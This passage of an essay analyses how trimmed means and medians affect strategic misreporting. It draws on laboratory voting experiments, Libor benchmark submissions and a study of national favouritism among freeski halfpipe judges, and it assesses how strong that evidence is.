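Switching from the plain average to the Olympic mean reduced the average misreport by 0.75 points, or about 4 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Switching to the median reduced it by almost eight points. With only three sessions for each rule, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of partial trimming, but it should have shown the large effect organisers hope for.

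The effect of trimming depended on where a student's ideal ranked in the group. Students with the lowest or highest ideal misreported by 1.89 points less under the Olympic mean than under the plain average, a significant difference. This fits the observation that a judge gains nothing by making a score more extreme if the rule already drops it. Students with the second or fourth ideal misreported slightly more under the Olympic mean, but the difference was not significant.

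Louis and colleagues attribute part of that increase to their choice of ideal numbers. Under the plain average, the equilibrium result matched the ideal of one of these students in about a third of cases, so that student had no reason to vote 1 or 100. Louis and colleagues describe such students as voting sincerely in equilibrium, which is not quite right. On the panel with ideal scores of 0, 0, .30, .36 and 1, the judge at .36 gets a result of .36 by reporting .80, which is moderate but not sincere.

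Under the median, students with the middle ideal voted less than three points from it, while those with the lowest or highest ideal voted almost 19 points from theirs. These larger deviations did not hurt them, because any vote on the correct side of the median gives the same result. A median panel's final score can therefore be reliable even when several individual scores are not.

Most votes under the two averaging rules were at the ends of the scale, but a substantial minority fell in between, which is more than the equilibrium allows. The groups' results were still close to the equilibrium because the students' departures from it partly offset one another.

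The 2023 journal version also reports how the rules affected the students' payoffs. More trimming is predicted to raise the average payoff and lower the minimum payoff, and Louis and colleagues conclude that the students' partial sincerity was too weak to cancel these effects.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Krumer and colleagues doubt that such experiments tell us much about judges. They quote Robert Aumann, who introduced the concept of strong equilibrium that Louis and colleagues were testing. Aumann objected that the payoffs in laboratory experiments are usually very small and the decisions unfamiliar, so that "the whole setup is artificial".

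The payoffs in Cyprus were small. The students received one euro for every 80 points, and only ten of the rounds counted. A student who moved the result four points closer to their ideal number earned another five cents if the round counted, and the chance of that was about one in eight, so the expected gain was less than a cent. Most votes under the averaging rules were still at the ends of the scale. If anything, the small stakes make this exaggeration more impressive, because they might have led students to vote carelessly or sincerely.

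A more serious limitation is that these students had no honest assessment to misreport. The software assigned them a number, and a student with an ideal of 35 who voted 1 was playing the game well. A judge who gives 1 to a run worth 35 is making a false statement under his or her own name. In the model of judges who dislike misreporting, the experiments correspond to the case where that dislike is close to zero. Krumer and colleagues make the related point that laboratory subjects have different goals by design, whereas judges are supposed to apply the same criteria to the same performance.

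### Dividing a budget

Voting on how to divide money between several projects is harder than voting on a single number. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, compared the plain average with a version of the median for this purpose. Their 120 subjects, mainly students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, voted in 24 fixed groups of five on how to split 100 units between three projects. Twelve groups used each rule, and the subjects cast 2,880 votes in total.

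The ordinary median doesn't work here, because the medians for the three projects may not add up to 100. Puppe and Rollmann used a normalized median, which scales all three medians by the same factor so that they do. In one of their groups, the ideal divisions were 20–20–60, 10–65–25, 10–8–82, 70–10–20 and 5–10–85. The medians are 10, 10 and 60, which add up to 80, so the rule multiplies each by 100/80 and gives 12.5, 12.5 and 75.

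The scaling makes it possible to manipulate the rule. If the first voter reports 35–35–30 instead of 20–20–60, the medians become 10, 10 and 30. Doubling them gives 20, 20 and 60, which is that voter's ideal division. None of the students in this position found this strategy. In two of the four sets of ideals, however, one voter had the median ideal for every project, and Puppe and Rollmann proved that sincere voting is then a Nash equilibrium.

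Payoffs fell much faster than in Cyprus as the result moved away from a voter's ideal. A result equal to the ideal earned 200 points, worth two euros, while a result with two of the 100 units moved from one project to another earned 105. Groups voted on each problem five times with each voter knowing only their own ideal, and later three times with each knowing everyone's.

Under the plain average, the students quickly learned to exaggerate. When they had no information about the others' ideals, 21 per cent of votes were sincere in the first round and only 2 per cent in the fifth, excluding one voter for whom sincerity was the equilibrium strategy. After each round, the students saw only the group's result, not the individual votes. This suggests that judges who regularly score together could learn to exaggerate without knowing what their colleagues want.

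About 36 per cent of votes under the plain average exactly matched the equilibrium that Puppe and Rollmann considered easiest to find, and nearly half were within 10 per cent of it. Exact matches were much rarer when the best vote was less obvious. In one group, three members wanted most of the money to go to the third project and were expected to put all 100 units there. A fourth member, whose ideal was 30–15–55, also liked the third project most but did best by putting everything on the first. Only 11 per cent of votes in such groups matched the equilibrium, although 28 per cent were the best reply to the previous round.

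Sincere votes were about three times as common under the normalized median (18.96 per cent) as under the plain average (6.18 per cent), but they were still rare. One might expect much more sincerity under the normalized median, since honesty was often a good strategy. About 60 per cent of the votes under this rule were best replies to sincere voting by the rest of the group, but most of these were not themselves sincere. Puppe and Rollmann found that when everyone knew the ideals, voters in the decisive position were sincere 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the others. Some students said in a questionnaire that they had tried to irritate the others by misrepresenting their preferences.

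Block, in a 2014 doctoral thesis at the same university, had found the same habit among voters who had to choose a single number. A federation that adopts the median should therefore not expect every score sheet to show what the judge thinks. The theory shows only that a sincere report is never worse than another, and people often pick another report that is equally good.

These insincere votes did little harm to the results. The average payoff was 39.27 points a round under the normalized median and 33.33 under the plain average. When everyone knew the ideals, 89 per cent of the results under the normalized median were efficient, compared with 65 per cent under the plain average. The equilibria that Puppe and Rollmann treated as natural predictions give the same divisions under both rules, so the difference must come from how people behaved. Unwanted equilibria, such as everyone voting for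 a division that nobody likes, were not a practical problem.

The design is less informative about the effect of knowing other voters' ideals, because every group voted without this information first and the students had more practice by the time they received it. Under the normalized median, 23.5 per cent of votes were sincere when everyone knew the ideals, compared with 16.2 per cent when they did not. The increase could come from the information or the practice.

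### Signs of milder misreporting

Marchese and Montefiori (2011), however, did not find strong misreporting under the plain average. In *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, groups chose the quantity of a public good by averaging their votes, and the results lay between those of sincere and fully strategic voting. Puppe and Rollmann still regard this study as consistent with their own, since some subjects exaggerated when the best strategy was easy to work out. The Cyprus groups' results also fell between the two benchmarks, though much closer to the strategic one.

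*Mean voting rule and strategical behavior* (2005), a working paper by Marchese and Montefiori, considers the average and the median, the same comparison that organisers face, as well as the role of voters' information. By then, theorists' models already gave conflicting predictions about how much people would misreport under the average.

Strategic voting also seems to be rarer when people vote on something real. In *Participation in voting over budget allocations*, Puppe and Rollmann (2022) let students in Karlsruhe divide actual money between a campus bike shop and a campus garden, using either the plain average or the median. They found much less strategic behaviour than laboratory experiments would suggest. They also expected more students to vote under the average, where every vote changes the result, but found no significant difference in turnout.

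This field experiment is closer to a real panel because the students' preferences were their own. It still differs from one, though, because the voters were not experts, had no official duty to be fair and took part voluntarily. It supports the view that people find it harder to misreport their own opinion than a number assigned by a computer, but it doesn't show how judges respond to trimming.

### Trimming in financial benchmarks

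Libor, for many years the main benchmark for interest rates on loans between banks, was a trimmed mean. It averaged the middle half of the rates that a panel of banks submitted, and those banks could profit if the benchmark moved in their favour.

In a January 2013 consultation report, IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, advised those who run benchmarks to consider how the calculation method affects the incentives of the people who supply the data. It wrote that trimmed averages "reduce the individual incentive to try to manipulate Benchmarks by large amounts". Krumer and colleagues omit "by large amounts" when they quote this sentence, so the claim sounds more general than it is and has less support from the theory.

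Suppose 15 banks on a panel of 16 submit rates of 3.00, 3.01, and so on up to 3.14 per cent. The last bank honestly estimates 3.07 but wants a lower benchmark. Under a plain average, submitting 2.07 lowers the benchmark by .0625. Under Libor's rule, submitting 3.03 or anything lower reduces it by .005, the most the bank can achieve. Trimming therefore removes most of the effect of a large lie, but it doubles the effect of submitting 3.03, which would lower the plain average by only .0025.

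IOSCO offered its statement as advice and gave no evidence that banks behave differently under trimming. In *The manipulation potential of Libor and Euribor* (2017), Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam calculated what would have happened to Libor without trimming. According to Krumer and colleagues, they found that manipulation would have had more effect on an untrimmed average.

Krumer and colleagues point out the weakness of this method. Eisl and co-authors never observed banks under an untrimmed rule, which might have led them to submit different rates. The simulation therefore shows how well trimming limits the influence of a given set of submissions, but not whether it makes submissions more honest, which is the question IOSCO's claim about incentives raises.

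Libor also shows that making reports public encourages honesty only if the people who see them reward accuracy. IOSCO noted that publishing each bank's submission gave banks a reason to submit low rates, because a bank that admitted to paying a high rate would look like a risky borrower.

### Halfpipe scores before and after trimming

Krumer and colleagues were the first to compare real judges with and without trimming. They could do this because FIS switched freeski halfpipe from the plain average to the Olympic mean in the 2018/19 season. They could also identify in advance the judges most likely to be biased, those scoring skiers from their own country.

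Krumer and colleagues collected scores from World Cups, World Championships and Olympic Games between the 2012/13 and 2023/24 seasons. They left out events with irregular panels and the 2020/21 season, which the pandemic had disrupted. This gave them 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs, awarded by 55 judges from 16 countries.

Their main method compares a judge's score for a compatriot's run with the other judges' scores for the same run, so it doesn't matter if skiers from countries with a judge on the panel are better. The method also allows for a judge who is generous or strict towards everyone in a particular season. If a judge gives all skiers a point more than the other judges do, that extra point for a compatriot does not count as favouritism.

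The table shows by how many points, on a scale of 0 to 100, judges favoured their compatriots. The standard error of each change, which measures its uncertainty, is in brackets:

| Competitions | Before trimming | Change | With trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.365 | −0.240 (0.168) | 0.125 |
| Men's | 0.343 | −0.236 (0.174) | 0.107 |
| Men's finals | 0.635 | −0.530 (0.220) | 0.105 |
| Women's | 0.384 | −0.213 (0.259) | 0.171 |
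| Women's finals | 0.477 | −0.009 (0.495) | 0.468 |

The bias was small even before the change, since an extra 0.365 points from one judge on a panel of five raises the final score by 0.073. In men's finals it was larger relative to the usual disagreement among judges about a run, at 29 per cent of the standard deviation. Krumer and colleagues compare this with estimates for other sports, ranging from 24 per cent in dressage to 47 per cent in figure skating.

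The share of times a compatriot judge gave the panel's highest score fell from 28.1 to 19.4 per cent in men's events and from 27.9 to 21.2 per cent in women's events. Part of the fall is unrelated to favouritism, because an unbiased judge gives the highest of five scores 20 per cent of the time and the highest of six scores 16.7 per cent of the time. Judges in women's events still gave their compatriots the top score significantly more often than chance would predict.

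The sixth judge also makes a biased judge less likely to give the highest score. If scores were normally distributed and favouritism had not changed, the larger panel alone would have reduced the share of top scores given by compatriots to about 24 per cent in both men's and women's events. So about half of the fall in the men's events needs another explanation. That remaining gap is a little over twice its standard error if every score is independent, but the same judges gave many of the scores, so the true uncertainty is larger. In the women's events the remaining gap is only about one standard error.

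### How strong the evidence is

Krumer and colleagues emphasise that the bias was statistically significant before the change and not significant afterwards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two estimates can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold without being reliably different. For the full set of scores, the fall in bias is not itself significant. It is 0.240 points, or 1.4 times its standard error, and a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 15 per cent of the time if the bias had not changed.

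A 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in bias runs from a fall of 0.57 points to a rise of 0.09. The interval for the bias that remained under trimming is about −0.12 to 0.37, which includes both zero and the 0.365 measured before. The data are therefore compatible with trimming having removed all of the bias or none of it.

The results for smaller groups of competitions are inconclusive. All the estimates point towards less favouritism, which is some evidence of an effect, but most of the groups overlap. The fall is significant at the 5 per cent level only in men's finals, and testing ten groups makes one such result fairly likely even without a real effect. The result for the men is plausible because stakes are highest and favouritism matters most in finals, but the estimate hardly changed in the women's finals, where the same argument applies. Krumer and colleagues suggest that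 style counts for more in women's events and leaves more room for bias, but they could not test this.

The change from five judges to six complicates the comparison of points as well. Krumer and colleagues measure favouritism as the gap between the compatriot's score and the average of the others. If the extra judge gives the same high score as the compatriot, this gap shrinks by a fifth even though nobody's behaviour has changed. They argue that a fifth is the most the extra judge can explain, while the estimated fall is two thirds. But subtracting that fifth leaves a fall of 0.167 points, which is only about one standard error.

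Another difficulty is that the judges changed. The data include 29 judges from before the rule change and 38 from afterwards, but only 55 in total, so 12 served in both periods. The statistical method adjusts for differences in how generous judges are overall, but not for differences in how much they favour compatriots. The same estimates could therefore arise if the new judges were simply fairer than those they replaced. Comparing the 12 judges with their own earlier scores would avoid this problem, but the sample would be much smaller. The skiers changed too, coming from 31 countries before the rule change and 20 afterwards.

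The automatic alert for large gaps between scores was introduced a year after trimming, so only one season had trimming without it. The alert did not reduce the spread of scores within runs, but it may still have made biased judges more careful, because a judge's bias of a third of a point toward a compatriot is too small to show up in the spread.

All these problems would matter less if some freeski panels had kept the old rule. Krumer and colleagues call their method difference-in-differences, which usually compares a group affected by a change with one that was not. Their two groups are compatriot and non-compatriot judges on the same panels, and the rule changed for both at once. If national favouritism was declining for other reasons, such as better training or closer public attention, the estimated effect of trimming would include that decline.

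Snowboard halfpipe could offer a partial check, because its scores have always been trimmed and FIS runs it too. If favouritism fell by a similar amount in snowboarding over the same years, the new rule in freeski could hardly be the reason. Krumer and colleagues also excluded some freeski qualifications with split panels and no trimming. Any held after the change would be useful for comparison, although a qualification with a large field differs from a final in other ways.

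The study is therefore good evidence that judges favoured their compatriots under the plain average. It provides suggestive evidence that they did so less under trimming, and still weaker evidence that trimming was the cause.

### Whether the halfpipe contradicts the theory

Favouritism fell by two thirds in the halfpipe study, whereas partial trimming hardly changed how much people misreported in the laboratory. The two studies don't disagree, however, about judges who want a compatriot to score as high as possible. Such judges resemble only the students with the lowest or highest ideals, who misreported about 10 per cent less under the Olympic mean. A reduction of that size is well within the halfpipe study's confidence interval.

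In theory, a biased judge may also exaggerate less under trimming even if dishonesty has no downside, because scoring a compatriot above the highest of the other scores doesn't help the compatriot any further. The theorems are mainly about the final score and the judges whose reports count, and we can learn little about those judges from the halfpipe data because nobody knows their ideal scores.

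The basic theory cannot explain why the bias was so small in both periods. A judge with no scruples would have reported 100 for every compatriot's run, but real judges added about a third of a point. The theory therefore fails under the plain average, before trimming began, and has to be repaired before it can be useful for analysing the change.

The model in which judges also dislike departing from an honest assessment can produce a bias of the right size. Before the change, the average score from compatriot judges was about 59. If these judges wanted 100 for their compatriots, a bias of 0.365 on a panel of five implies that they put about 23 times as much weight on honesty as on the final score. With the same weight and six judges, the model predicts a bias of about 0.30 under trimming. Trimming doesn't affect this prediction, because small exaggerations have the same expected effect whether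 or not the rule drops the extreme scores. The estimated bias was 0.125, a little more than one standard error below the prediction, so the data can't reject the hypothesis that trimming itself changed nothing.

If the larger fall is real, the weight on honesty would have had to rise from about 23 to nearly 60. Reputation could explain this increase, since a judge who repeatedly gives compatriots the highest score now has those scores visibly struck out, but Krumer and colleagues did not measure reputation directly.

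FIS could test this explanation without changing how it calculates scores. On some panels that use the plain average, it could mark the highest and lowest scores on the published sheet but still count them. Judges would have the same influence on the result, but standing out would be more embarrassing. If favouritism fell on those panels too, reputation would be enough to explain the drop.
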